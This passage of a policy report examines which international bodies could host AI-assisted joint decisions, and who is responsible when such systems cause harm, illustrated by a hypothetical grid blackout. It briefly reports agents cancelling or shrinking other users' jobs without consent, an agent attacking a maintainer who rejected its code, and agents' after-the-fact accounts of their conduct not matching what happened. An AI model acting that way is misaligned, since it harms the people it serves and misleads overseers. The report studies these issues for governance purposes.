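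The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents kept to their assigned parts, so fewer teams tested the whole program, noticed the harm or tried to fix it. Those three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was weaker in the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a designated lead who could change anyone's work. The study used only Claude models, and one of them judged the transcripts.

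In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different user. The 77 scenarios involved a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue of software changes, and group orders or bookings. A single coordinator serving everyone generally did better than a team of separate agents. With the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. As teams grew, fewer agents did anything. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, which Opus 5 never did.

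In the group orders, one user made a special request, such as only a side dish. That request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94% of cases, but the agent read it before ordering in only 47–67%. Putting one agent in charge of checkout barely helped. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed orders. In the clinic, clearer instructions were enough for teams to outperform the coordinator, so the remedy depends on why a team is failing.

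### Bargaining without an answer key

These findings apply best to work where someone eventually learns the right answer. A PHP maintainer can try to reproduce a reported flaw, and an oil company can send someone to look at a valve. Satellite operators get weaker feedback. If an engineer ignores a warning of a 1 in 5,000 chance of collision, the satellite will almost certainly pass safely anyway, so one safe pass is little evidence that the decision was sound. Operators can still compare thousands of predicted close approaches with the actual passing distances.

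Climate negotiators have no answer key of this kind. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it is hard to tell whether a machine has unduly influenced an overseer when the correct outcome is disputed. Diplomats also act for a government, which may have told them to reject a compromise that would benefit the group. In an experiment, that refusal would count as a mistake, even though the diplomats were following instructions. The participants in the medical trials had no such conflict, and those in the Habermas Machine study spoke only for themselves.

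*Worse Together* comes closest to diplomacy because its agents represented people with competing wishes. But the researchers could mostly score the outcome against a known optimum, and states have not agreed on what an optimal climate deal would be. The coordinator also saw every user's request, and a delegation would be unwise to tell its lowest acceptable offer to a system that also works for the other side. A secretariat could block agents from committing until they have read each other's messages. This would not require the same trust, because the secretariat would not need to see anyone's instructions.

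## Which existing international bodies could host joint decisions?

A secretariat that stops AI agents from committing before they have read each other's messages would have to belong to a host body, an existing organisation that would give it a mandate, staff, procedures and legal standing. Several candidates could take on an AI adviser now. Few could authorise an AI system to act, because states have given the organisations themselves so little authority, and none could give an AI system a vote.

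### Five tests for a host

A good host would pass five tests:

- Its mandate covers the problem. A body set up to discuss AI has no business telling a satellite operator to move.
- It has the technical capacity to run an AI system and to notice when the system is wrong.
- Its members include the states whose conduct matters. A traffic rule for orbit that left out the United States or China would miss a large share of the satellites.
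- It can decide at the speed of the problem, which may be minutes in cyber defence and years in climate policy.
- It has the power to act, meaning that it can do something itself or oblige someone else to.

The roles an international body can give an AI system depend largely on the body's own powers. Any body can use an AI adviser, but none can delegate authority it doesn't have, so a body that only makes recommendations can at most let an AI system issue them. Making an AI system a member would require changing the body's founding rules, which typically reserve seats for states.

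The proxy role could fit within the existing rules of many UN meetings. These meetings let accredited organisations speak and generally don't require them to disclose who or what drafted a statement. A representative could therefore read out a statement written by an AI proxy. It would count as the organisation's own, and delegates could question the representative about it. Letting a proxy speak in its own name would require a new category of speaker.

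### The UN's panel and dialogue on AI

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence about AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners, and held its first session in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, writes that these UN processes cannot produce binding rules on AI, and that nobody in them is discussing a treaty to regulate it.

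The panel can report quickly for a UN body. Its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* came out on September 21, 2026, about two months after the events it examined. Its subject is AI, so it could tell a space or climate body whether a system was reliable, but it could not decide anything about orbits or emissions. Its present rules allow an AI adviser that helps the experts sift research. The General Assembly could widen the mandate with a new resolution, which is much simpler than amending a treaty, but an AI delegate would still have nothing to do unless the panel was also given operations to run.

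The Dialogue has even less power, which makes it a good place to try out an AI proxy. A poor performance would not change any decision, and delegates could learn what questioning a proxy is like. An accredited organisation could sponsor the proxy under current arrangements, ideally with the approval of the people the proxy would speak for.

A delegate would require the Dialogue to have tasks of its own, and the United States opposes moves in that direction. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has no veto in the General Assembly, so other states could outvote it, but they could not make it take part.

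### Standards for AI agents

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, is working on how to verify an AI agent's identity and authority, a problem that every other host would face. For example, when a satellite operator's agent receives a message asking the operator to move a satellite, it needs to know whether the message comes from another operator's agent or an impostor, and whether the sender has authority to promise anything in return.

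In July 2026, ITU announced a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents (ITU, 2026). Focus groups are the agency's usual way to gather experts before a formal standard exists (Constantin, 2026). Le Poidevin reported that this one was due to meet first in Paris in November and then in Geneva. ITU's terms of reference for the group include criteria for assessing whether people can oversee an agent and trace what it did. The focus group belongs to a permanent study group, which would have to turn its findings into a standard.

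Even a finished standard would usually be voluntary. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), by the legal scholar Jianyun Huang, notes that the ITU's recommendations gain force when governments write them into national law, but the agency cannot compel anyone to follow them. But the ITU also administers the Radio Regulations, a binding treaty under which states register the frequencies and orbits their satellites use.

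The focus group's rules allow an AI adviser, but the group has no authority to delegate. The wider agency is a better candidate because its staff check each country's satellite filings against the Radio Regulations. An AI delegate could approve routine filings if member states instructed the staff to accept its results without reviewing each one and allowed appeals to a person. This modest role would give an AI delegated authority inside a UN agency.

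### China's new organisation

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025, now has a founding treaty. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls it an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Twenty-nine states signed the treaty in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, and eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). Its member list includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or any member of the European Union.

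EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that in November China became the first of 38 founding members to approve the treaty, and that preparations for full operation were continuing. The treaty takes effect after three ratifications, so at least two more states still had to ratify it at that point.

WAICO will have a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council must try for consensus, but if that fails it can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, provided two-thirds of all members attend. With the 29 original signatories as members, 20 would make a quorum, and 14 votes would carry a decision if all 20 voted. (Magliveras gives 13, which is just short of two-thirds of 20.) With 38 members, 18 votes could be enough. If only three states had ratified, two would make a quorum, and a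 single vote could carry a decision if the other state abstained.

These rules would let WAICO decide things that a consensus body could not, but its mandate is narrower than its name suggests. The treaty limits it to civilian AI and gives it tasks such as sharing technology, aligning standards and matching members that need AI services with members that can supply them. An AI delegate could probably do some of that matching under the present text if the Council told the Secretariat to use one. WAICO would need a new mandate to direct satellites or inspect power stations. Admitting an AI as a member would require amending the treaty, because membership is open only to states.

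WAICO's funding could also complicate its choice of AI system. Magliveras points out that the treaty allows contributions from companies if the Council approves them and they don't distort the organisation's purposes. A company could therefore help fund WAICO and also supply the model it uses. SESEC asks whether WAICO's open membership will produce genuine pluralism or lead members to adopt Chinese standards by default. CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance* describes China's bid for leadership as "more aspirational than impactful" so far, but warns Europe not to dismiss it.

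### Orbit: a committee with no radar

The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space has the clearest mandate for orbital traffic. It dates from 1959, helped draft the Outer Space Treaty, and has more than 100 member states, including the United States, China and Russia. It decides by consensus and reports to the General Assembly. Its guidelines on keeping orbits usable, finished in 2019 after about nine years of negotiation, are voluntary.

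That pace is reasonable for agreeing on who should move and how much notice to give, but too slow for a conjunction two days away. The committee's secretariat keeps a register of objects launched into space but does not run a collision-warning service. Current rules would allow an AI adviser in the secretariat and an AI proxy sponsored by an observer organisation. Before an AI could serve as a delegate, states would have to give the committee a traffic service to run, through either a binding treaty or a General Assembly mandate that operators could ignore.

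National traffic services can act quickly but lack international authority. The US government's Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS) can screen a planned path quickly, and its software can send warnings without a person approving each one, so its rules already leave room for delegation. But it answers to a single government and cannot order a foreign satellite to move. The United States could let an AI system choose manoeuvres for American operators by writing that authority into their licences. Foreign operators would have to consent by contract, or their governments by treaty.

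The committee could agree on rules, and TraCSS and its European and Chinese counterparts could apply them. Civil aviation offers a precedent. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state that departs from an international aviation standard must tell the International Civil Aviation Organization how its practice differs. Huang credits this duty, rather than sanctions, with the near-universal adoption of aviation standards.

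A space version could let a country keep a stricter threshold for its crewed station as long as it published it. Had such a rule existed during the dispute over China's Tiangong station, each side would at least have known what the other considered dangerous. States could try this as a voluntary guideline, but a binding duty to notify would require a treaty.

### Cyber defence: slow meetings and a fast directory

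The UN's work on cybersecurity gained a permanent body in 2026, the Global Mechanism, which is open to every UN member and proceeds by consensus. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), summarises the body's first substantive plenary, held in New York from July 20 to 24. (ICTs are information and communications technologies.) Delegates discussed threats, voluntary norms, international law, ways to build confidence between states, and help for countries with less expertise.

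States have struggled to reach consensus in this field. The Stimson Center's *Discord and Diplomacy* describes how the mechanism's predecessor nearly failed to adopt its report in 2023. The chair won over Russia and a group of other states by adding two footnotes, one of which referred to proposals for new legally binding obligations. A body that has this much trouble agreeing on a report will not approve blocking an attack while it is under way.

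Governments could act much faster through the mechanism's directory of contact points. Each participating government names diplomats and technical staff whom other governments can reach in an emergency. The directory doesn't oblige anyone to help, but the response to methane alerts suggests that knowing whom to call helps a lot. An AI adviser could find the right contact, translate a request and draft a reply. It might be most useful for routine tasks, such as noticing that a listed official has left the job.

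UNIDIR already uses AI as something like an adviser. AI tools drafted its summary of the July meeting, and people then reviewed and revised it. The page includes a warning that errors may remain, a form for corrections, and a note that a state's omission does not imply that it disagreed. These safeguards are sensible for a summary that nobody has to act on, but a chair who used the same tools to decide which objections needed an answer would need a stronger one, such as letting each delegation check its own entry before relying on it.

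Accredited organisations also took part in a dialogue at the July meeting, so one of them could sponsor a proxy. To create a delegate, states would have to agree by consensus on a standing instruction, for example that an AI system may forward warnings that are already public and follow up with contacts who don't reply. Only people should handle secret warnings. An AI system that blocked traffic or changed software inside a country would need that country's consent, which a vote in the mechanism could not replace.

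### Climate: agreement without a voting rule

The parties to the UN climate convention never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide nearly everything by consensus. Chairs have sometimes interpreted consensus loosely. At Cancún in 2010, the chair declared a package adopted although Bolivia objected. This works against one isolated country, but a chair who overrode a large emitter might get the decision adopted and lose the cooperation of the country whose cuts mattered most.

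The convention is otherwise well suited to hosting joint decisions. Nearly every state belongs to it, although the United States announced in January 2026 that it would leave. Its secretariat handles emissions reports and has long experience with technical data. The parties can write binding duties, though they have few ways to punish a government that ignores them. Yearly summits are slow, but emissions policy rarely requires overnight decisions.

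An AI adviser could compare national reports with outside estimates and flag large gaps. An AI proxy representing herders or low-lying villages could also take part fairly easily through an observer organisation, since the convention admits qualified organisations as observers unless a third of the parties present object.

The Paris Agreement's compliance committee could delegate some of its work to an AI system. When a country fails to submit its required climate plan, the committee takes up the case without needing a complaint from another state. It helps countries comply and cannot punish them. Parties could amend its procedures so that an AI system opens the file and sends the first letter, and people decide what to do next. Checking whether a document is missing requires little judgement, so a government would have difficulty blaming the AI system.

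Making an AI system a voting member would require amending the convention, which gives votes only to its parties. If consensus fails, three-quarters of the parties present and voting can adopt an amendment. It takes effect only after three-quarters of all parties accept it, and only for those that have accepted it. The parties cannot agree on a voting rule for their own decisions, so they are unlikely to approve an amendment that gives an AI system a vote.

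Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has proposed a new climate council that would work around some of these limits. He told the General Assembly in September 2025 that a council linked to it should have the strength and legitimacy to monitor whether states keep their commitments. The Assembly could create the council by resolution, as it created the Human Rights Council in 2006 despite American opposition, and could let it decide by majority vote. The council would suit an AI adviser that checked pledges against satellite data every month instead of every few years.

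The General Assembly can only make recommendations on matters like these, so a council it set up could report that a country had broken a promise but couldn't order that country to close a coal plant. Binding powers would probably require an amendment to the UN Charter. Two-thirds of UN members would have to ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Until then, an AI delegate on the council could do little more than publish its findings automatically.

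### The candidates compared

| Body | Mandate | Technical capacity | Membership | Speed | Power to act | Most demanding AI role under present rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Evidence on AI | Strong on AI | 40 experts | Months | None | Adviser |
| Global Dialogue | Discussion of AI | Little | All UN members and invited groups | Periodic sessions | None | Proxy, with a human speaker |
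| ITU focus group | Groundwork for standards on AI agents | Strong | Experts from many sectors | Months to years | None, though ITU radio rules bind states | Adviser |
| WAICO | Civilian AI | Still to be built | 38 founding members, without the US or EU | Yearly plenary, with votes | Little, and not yet running in November | Delegate for matching requests with offers, once running |
| UN space committee | Peaceful uses of space | No traffic service | More than 100 states | Years | Recommends | Proxy, with a human speaker |
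| TraCSS | Space traffic data | Strong | One government, with outside users | Minutes | Warns operators | Delegate for warnings |
| UN cyber mechanism | State conduct in cyberspace | Small | All UN members | Yearly plenary, with a faster directory | Recommends | Proxy, with a human speaker |
| UN climate convention | Climate change | Strong on reported data | Nearly all states | Yearly summit | Sets duties, with weak enforcement | Proxy, with a human speaker |
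| Lula's climate council | Monitoring of pledges | Undecided | Undecided | Could be faster, with votes | Would probably only recommend | Adviser, if states create it |

No candidate passes all five tests. The bodies with the broadest membership are slow and can mostly only make recommendations. The fastest, TraCSS, is run by a single government, which allows it to host a delegate but may also make other governments distrust it.

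### Extend an old body or found a new one?

An existing body already has members, staff, a budget and legal standing, which may include immunity from national courts. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for governing AI, finds that states have increasingly preferred to extend existing rules or adapt existing organisations rather than create new ones. It warns that proposals modelled on organisations set up decades ago often underestimate how much world politics has changed since.

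The main drawback of using an existing body is that its voting rules would still apply. Adding an AI adviser to the climate secretariat would improve the secretariat's papers, but members would keep their vetoes. Founders of a new organisation could write the AI system's role, its limits and a majority rule into the treaty. Such a treaty can be agreed quickly, as WAICO went from proposal to signature in about a year.

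The treaty was concluded that quickly partly because it requires little of its members and partly because of who was absent. Huang wanted a stronger WAICO, with authority to set binding safety standards and monitor compliance. Huang compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check what states do with nuclear material, but notes that the agency's statute took many years to conclude. To address this, Huang suggests starting with a framework convention and adding protocols as agreement grows. Climate negotiators did this, starting with the 1992 convention and adding the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. This approach kept nearly all countries involved for three decades, but emissions rose over that period.

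Huang's plan and the World Council for Cooperative Intelligence are both about governing AI. The case for a new organisation is weaker when the aim is to govern with AI, because the obstacle is usually that states don't consent. A state that refuses to let the space committee direct its satellites has no obvious reason to let a new body do so. It is generally better to extend existing bodies, starting with tasks that don't require amending their mandates. A new body makes sense for work that no existing body does, such as testing the AI systems that all the others would use.

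### One central body or several?

A single organisation for all joint decisions would spare small states from sending experts to five different meetings. It could also test each model once and keep one record of its failures. The Security Council is one candidate, since it can bind every UN member and held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of advanced AI in September 2026. But any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, and the Center on International Cooperation describes the United States and China as taking opposite positions.

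A central body would also let a dispute in one field block decisions in another. A state angry about a cyber attack could hold up a rule on satellite traffic to gain leverage. If all three fields relied on the same AI system, one flaw could affect satellites, networks and emissions records at the same time. The fields also need different things from a host. Cyber defence needs contacts who answer at night, while climate mitigation needs figures that governments will trust for decades.

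The literature review describes a "decentralized but coordinated" alternative, in which existing organisations adapt to AI within their own fields. Huang wants one organisation but would also split some work among specialised bodies with their own protocols and voting rules. For joint decisions, several hosts could share ITU standards for identifying agents and the scientific panel's assessments, while keeping their own authority over satellites, networks or emissions. They would need to alert one another quickly when an AI system failed. This arrangement is more complicated than a single organisation, but it allows joint decisions on orbital traffic, where operators already cooperate, to begin before there is agreement on climate.

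The Center on International Cooperation sees coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and UN processes advancing in parallel. It suggests that they might eventually come together at the UN.

### What the Manchester Compact would rule out

Britain wants states to agree on a limit on AI that would apply whichever body hosted joint decisions. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced on November 30 that Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its 2027 G20 presidency. The compact's core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Its four guardrails are that AI does what people want and people can step in when it goes wrong, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks,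 and that AI serves the public good and is kept from people who would misuse it.

Most of this concerns governing AI, but the demand for control would also limit joint governance. Advisers and proxies would be unaffected as long as people really made the decisions. A delegate would be acceptable if somebody could tell that it was failing and intervene. The satellite system that gives engineers an hour to cancel a manoeuvre would therefore be acceptable. An agent that blocks suspicious traffic within a second is harder to classify, because a person can lift the block but cannot prevent it. The compact would forbid this agent if "control" means approving each act, but would allow it if "control" means setting limits and reversing mistakes. Under either meaning, the compact would forbid an agent that altered computers abroad in ways nobody could repair.

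The principle would probably rule out an AI member. In a body that works by consensus, its objection could stop every human member from acting. Under majority voting it would have less power, but its vote would still decide the result whenever the human members split evenly. States could agree to ignore its vote in those cases, but then the vote could never change the result and would only be advice. One could argue that people would keep control if they could remove the AI system at any time. That would satisfy a loose reading of the principle, provided the system had no say in its own removal.

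The G20 could host few joint decisions itself, since it has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat and its declarations do not bind members. But it brings the United States and the European Union together with five WAICO members: China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. The US government's objection to "global governance" of AI could still block the compact, although a promise that each government will keep its own people in charge is easier to accept than a new authority above governments.

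## Why is it hard to say who is responsible for a joint decision?

Promising to keep people in charge of an AI system does not settle which of them is responsible when it does harm. A person is normally to blame for something only if they had control, meaning that they could have acted otherwise, and either knew what they were doing or had no good excuse for not knowing. In a joint decision, control and knowledge may belong to different people, or to nobody.

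"Responsible" can also mean having caused a harm, being to blame for it, having to explain it, or having to make up for it. A driver whose brakes fail without warning causes a crash but is not to blame for it. A minister may have to explain to the public a failure that was nobody's fault. A parent may have to replace a neighbour's window after a child breaks it, though the parent did nothing wrong.

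### A blackout

Suppose three neighbouring countries run a joint centre to protect their power grids. An AI system there monitors the grids' control traffic and keeps learning from it. If the system estimates the chance of a cyberattack at above 90%, it may order a region disconnected to stop the attack from spreading. The order takes effect unless the duty officer cancels it within four minutes.

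One winter night, the system reports a 96% chance of an attack. The officer sees the score, a countdown and a cancel button, and does not cancel the order. The grid company disconnects the region, which cannot generate enough electricity by itself, and 400,000 homes lose power for nine hours. A man who depends on a breathing machine at home dies. The suspected attack was a contractor updating the software at a substation.

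### A machine that nobody could predict

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible for a machine's results if it works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. The manual gives the operator control by explaining what the machine will do, but no manual can explain this for a machine that keeps learning after delivery.

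Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns which ground is hard to cross. If it drives into a hole, its operator can say nobody told it to go there. The programmer can say the program was sound and the rover chose its route using what it had learned on Mars. Matthias concludes that blaming either of them would be unjust. Society must therefore either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks is unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and nobody meets the usual conditions for being held responsible.

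Suppose the AI system in the grid case had learned from recent exercises that software changes at night tend to precede attacks. Its developer could not have known this. Matthias also argues that people cannot supervise a machine that is much faster or better informed than they are, and the system was both much faster and better informed than the officer.

The gap is smaller for automation that follows fixed rules, such as Starlink's manoeuvring system, because an engineer can find the rule behind a mistake. Many language models also stop learning once released, but they can still be hard to predict.

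### Too many hands

The blackout would raise a second difficulty even if the AI system were perfectly predictable. Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) calls this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

| Who | What they did | What they might say |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor | Did not log the update | "Nobody told me that the AI system checked the log." |
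| The three ministries | Set the 90% threshold | "Our engineers recommended it." |
| The centre's director | Cut the night shift from two officers to one | "The budget left me no choice." |
| The developer | Supplied a system that keeps learning | "It had changed since we delivered it." |
| The grid company | Carried out the order | "If we had refused, the centre would have cut the line itself." |
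| The duty officer | Did not cancel the order | "I had four minutes and a number." |

Thompson later argued in *Designing Responsibility* (2017) that many such excuses are weaker than they sound. Ignorance is no excuse if it was negligent, so it matters whether the contractor should have asked about the log. People who say they had no choice usually had a choice between unpleasant options, and the director could have warned the ministries that one officer was not enough. The grid company's excuse fails because anyone who acted in its place could use it too, and then nobody would be responsible.

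But rejecting the excuses solves only part of the problem. Skipping a log entry and cutting a shift are ordinary faults, and even together they seem much less serious than a death and 400,000 homes without power. Thompson accepts that an organisation can do more harm than the total for which its members are individually to blame.

### Blame for the nearest person

The public may blame someone long before anyone has examined these excuses. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for a system they barely controlled. The operator then protects the technology's reputation by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

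One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, now in control, raised the nose when they should have lowered it. The plane's design made their confusion worse, because the stall warning stopped at very steep angles and sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

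Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which an operator seemed able to intervene.

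The grid case fits that description. By breakfast, reporters would know that an officer had a cancel button and did not press it, but probably not that the officer's screen showed nothing about the substation. The officer may deserve some blame, since four minutes is long enough to phone the grid company, but it would be unfair to blame the officer for the threshold and the staffing as well.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns of the same pattern in medicine, where a nurse may take the blame for failing to catch a chatbot's dangerous advice. Elish and *Unsafe at any AUC* illustrate the pattern with selected cases, which cannot show how common it is. In a related experiment, reported in *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had an AI system limit human overseers to six, four, two or one possible interventions. Overseers with fewer options did not hold the AI system or its developer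 any more responsible.

Some theories of responsibility could make the problem worse. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) places responsibility "downstream", with whoever accepts an output and acts on it, because they could have refused. In the grid case, this points first to the officer and the grid company. But the paper also gives ultimate responsibility to the AI agent's owner, which here is the centre.

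### Is there really a gap?

One reply to Matthias is that somebody chose to use the system. The ministries could have predicted that a blackout would happen at some point, even if they could not have predicted this one. Suppose tests had shown that the AI system wrongly orders a disconnection in 1 of every 500 alerts, and the centre receives 250 alerts a year. The chance of at least one wrong disconnection in five years is then 1 − 0.998^1,250, or about 92%. Thompson argues that an executive can be responsible for a particular mistake without having foreseen it, as long as the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable.

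This makes the ministries responsible for taking the risk, but they may have been right to take it. If the system had also stopped several real attacks, each worse than the blackout, the ministries would owe the man's family an explanation, but it would be odd to blame them for a sound decision. The reply also fails if something the system learned after the tests raised its error rate, unless the ministries should have tested it again.

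Another reply is that the organisation itself can be responsible. The centre can apologise, pay compensation and change its procedures, none of which the duty officer could do alone. Thompson points out that a government can fine or condemn an organisation without first deciding whether it is a moral agent. But if only the organisation is responsible, the careless contractor and the careful engineer are equally guilty or equally excused. Taxpayers in three countries fund the centre, so any fine or compensation would come partly from the people who lost power. The governments could also close the centre and open another under a new name. The centre could then become what *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) calls an "accountability sink", a structure that absorbs blame so that nobody has to answer.

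People may also accept responsibility in advance. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that a person set an AI agent's purpose, limits and conditions for calling in a human before it acts, then inspect the record and revise those instructions. That person must answer for harm within the scope of their role even if they did nothing wrong. They may be able to justify the decision by showing that it was right, or excuse it by admitting that it was wrong but showing that they couldn't reasonably have known. They are open to blame only if they can do neither.

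Baum and colleagues argue that a person can have to answer for a harm they could not foresee, because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. In the grid case, the official who signed the standing order would have to answer to the dead man's family, despite being asleep at the time. The family would be entitled to an answer even if no engineer could reconstruct the AI system's reasoning.

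This is the best of the three replies for a joint centre, because it makes a person with real power over the system answer to the people the system harmed. It still doesn't establish who should pay. An institution could also keep good documents without any real inspection, or make a junior official sign, creating a new moral crumple zone. Baum and colleagues leave out cases with several AI agents or several people in charge of them, which is a gap for a centre that belongs to three governments.

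Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. On this view, holding one person more responsible doesn't make the others less so, and the official and the developer can each be fully answerable for the blackout. Someone still has to decide who must answer first, because each may otherwise wait for the other.

The point about the pie also weakens a mathematical argument for the gap. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, model groups in which people and AI systems influence one another, as when the officer's past decisions train the system and its scores shape the officer's next ones. They prove that above a certain level of AI autonomy, no way of assigning responsibility to individuals can meet four conditions:

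- Nobody is responsible without having contributed to the outcome.
- Nobody is responsible for more than they could foresee.
- Somebody has more than a trivial share.
- The shares add up to the whole.

The impossibility result depends on all four conditions, and the last one treats responsibility as a fixed total to be divided into shares. Someone who rejects that condition can accept the proof and still hold individuals responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga recommend sharing responsibility among groups above the threshold.

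### Could the AI system take the blame?

The AI system helped cause the blackout and could produce an explanation. But *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) warns that an agent composes its account of its own conduct afterwards, so the account may not describe what happened.

Blame also requires someone who can bear it. Nguyen and colleagues note that nobody can imprison an AI system or make it feel remorse. The centre could switch it off, but that would be no more a punishment than switching off a faulty circuit breaker. Retraining might prevent another blackout without the system admitting fault. The system could write a moving apology to the man's family, but an apology normally expresses regret and a commitment to do better. Nobody can reliably tell whether the system feels regret, and the next version may not be bound by this one's promises.

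Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) that sanctions can be useful even if we don't know whether an AI system is conscious. Under maritime law, a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for harm when the owner is out of reach. Courts might similarly seize an AI agent's money or "arrest" its software. This makes most sense for an agent with no known owner. Nguyen and colleagues discuss an agent built on the open-source system OpenClaw that attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Nobody could identify its operator. The grid centre, by contrast, has three known owners, all of them governments. Setting aside money in the AI system's name might help the family, but it would compensate them at the expense of whoever supplied the money rather than punish the machine.

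Blaming the AI system could even reduce the family's compensation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, points out that somebody has to bear any share of fault that people assign to an AI system. If an inquiry assigned 40% of the fault to the system and no person or organisation took on that share, the family might receive only 60% of the full amount.

### What an institution can do

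The centre could name an owner for each class of decision, such as blocking traffic or disconnecting homes. This would mainly ease the problem of many hands. Thompson recommends appointing overseers to find and correct faults in an organisation's structure, so that people know whom to blame if faults go uncorrected. The overseers need to be independent but also know the organisation well, and these aims conflict because inside knowledge often comes from friendships with the people they oversee. The owner of disconnection decisions would also need the power to change the threshold and the night shift, or they would just be another person blamed for other people's choices.

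Publishing limits on what the AI system may do without human approval does most to narrow the responsibility gap, because people then make the important choice while they still have control and can find out what they need to know. The governments might let the system isolate a single substation but require two people to approve disconnecting a region. Before the blackout, the man's family could then have objected that the rules ignored people on breathing machines. The centre should publish which acts the system may take and how much harm it may risk, but keep the detection threshold secret, since an attacker who knew it could stay just below 90%.

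Decision logs best protect the duty officer from becoming a moral crumple zone, because they can prove what was on the screen and how much time was left. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* recommends relying on records that the surrounding infrastructure captures at the time, rather than on the agent's own reports. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified records that investigators could use to trace what caused a harmful outcome involving several AI agents. Logs also help with the problem of many hands by showing who did what, but they can't give people control they didn't have. Baum and colleagues add that a million entries nobody can read are of little use for oversight.

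An independent incident review can look beyond the officer to the contractor, the director and the ministries, so it eases both the moral crumple zone and the problem of many hands. Reviewers have to decide whether to name individuals. The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 chose not to assign individual blame, and one of its chairs later said that a list of culprits would have destroyed the commission. Thompson argues that leaving out individual responsibility makes a review a worse guide for later officials. But the contractor may be less willing to admit skipping the log if the admission could end a career. The reviewers could promise not to punish honest mistakes that people report promptly, but still name officials who ignored known dangers.

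A careful report published two years later may not save the officer's reputation, so the reviewers could publish the basic log within days and their judgement afterwards. The reviewers should come from outside the three governments, because each government would have a reason to prefer a report that blamed the other two.

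## Who answers for the harm under international law?

An incident review can establish what went wrong, but it cannot make a government pay compensation. Claims between countries depend on a two-step legal test, which differs from moral blame. The first step, attribution, is to determine whether an act counts as the act of a particular state or international organisation. The second, breach, is to determine whether the act broke an obligation that the state or organisation had under international law.

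The UN's International Law Commission, a group of legal experts who codify international law, set out this test for states in 2001 and for international organisations in 2011. Article 1 of the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) reads: "Every internationally wrongful act of a State entails the international responsibility of that State."

In the earlier case, State A's AI agent cuts off a hospital in State B, despite a treaty that forbids it. If the agent had belonged to a criminal gang instead, B's claim against A would probably fail at attribution, though A might still be responsible for failing to take reasonable care to stop the gang. If the agent was A's but no treaty or other rule protected the hospital, the claim would fail at breach, however much harm the agent did. If B proves both attribution and breach, A must stop, promise not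 to do it again and repair the damage.

Neither set of articles is a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of both and commended them to governments. States and courts nevertheless treat the 2001 articles as an authoritative statement of customary law, which binds all states. The 2011 articles carry less weight because the commission had little practice to draw on. Lawyers widely accept that an organisation answers for its own breaches, but they disagree about how many of the detailed rules are customary law.

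### Is an AI agent's act the state's act?

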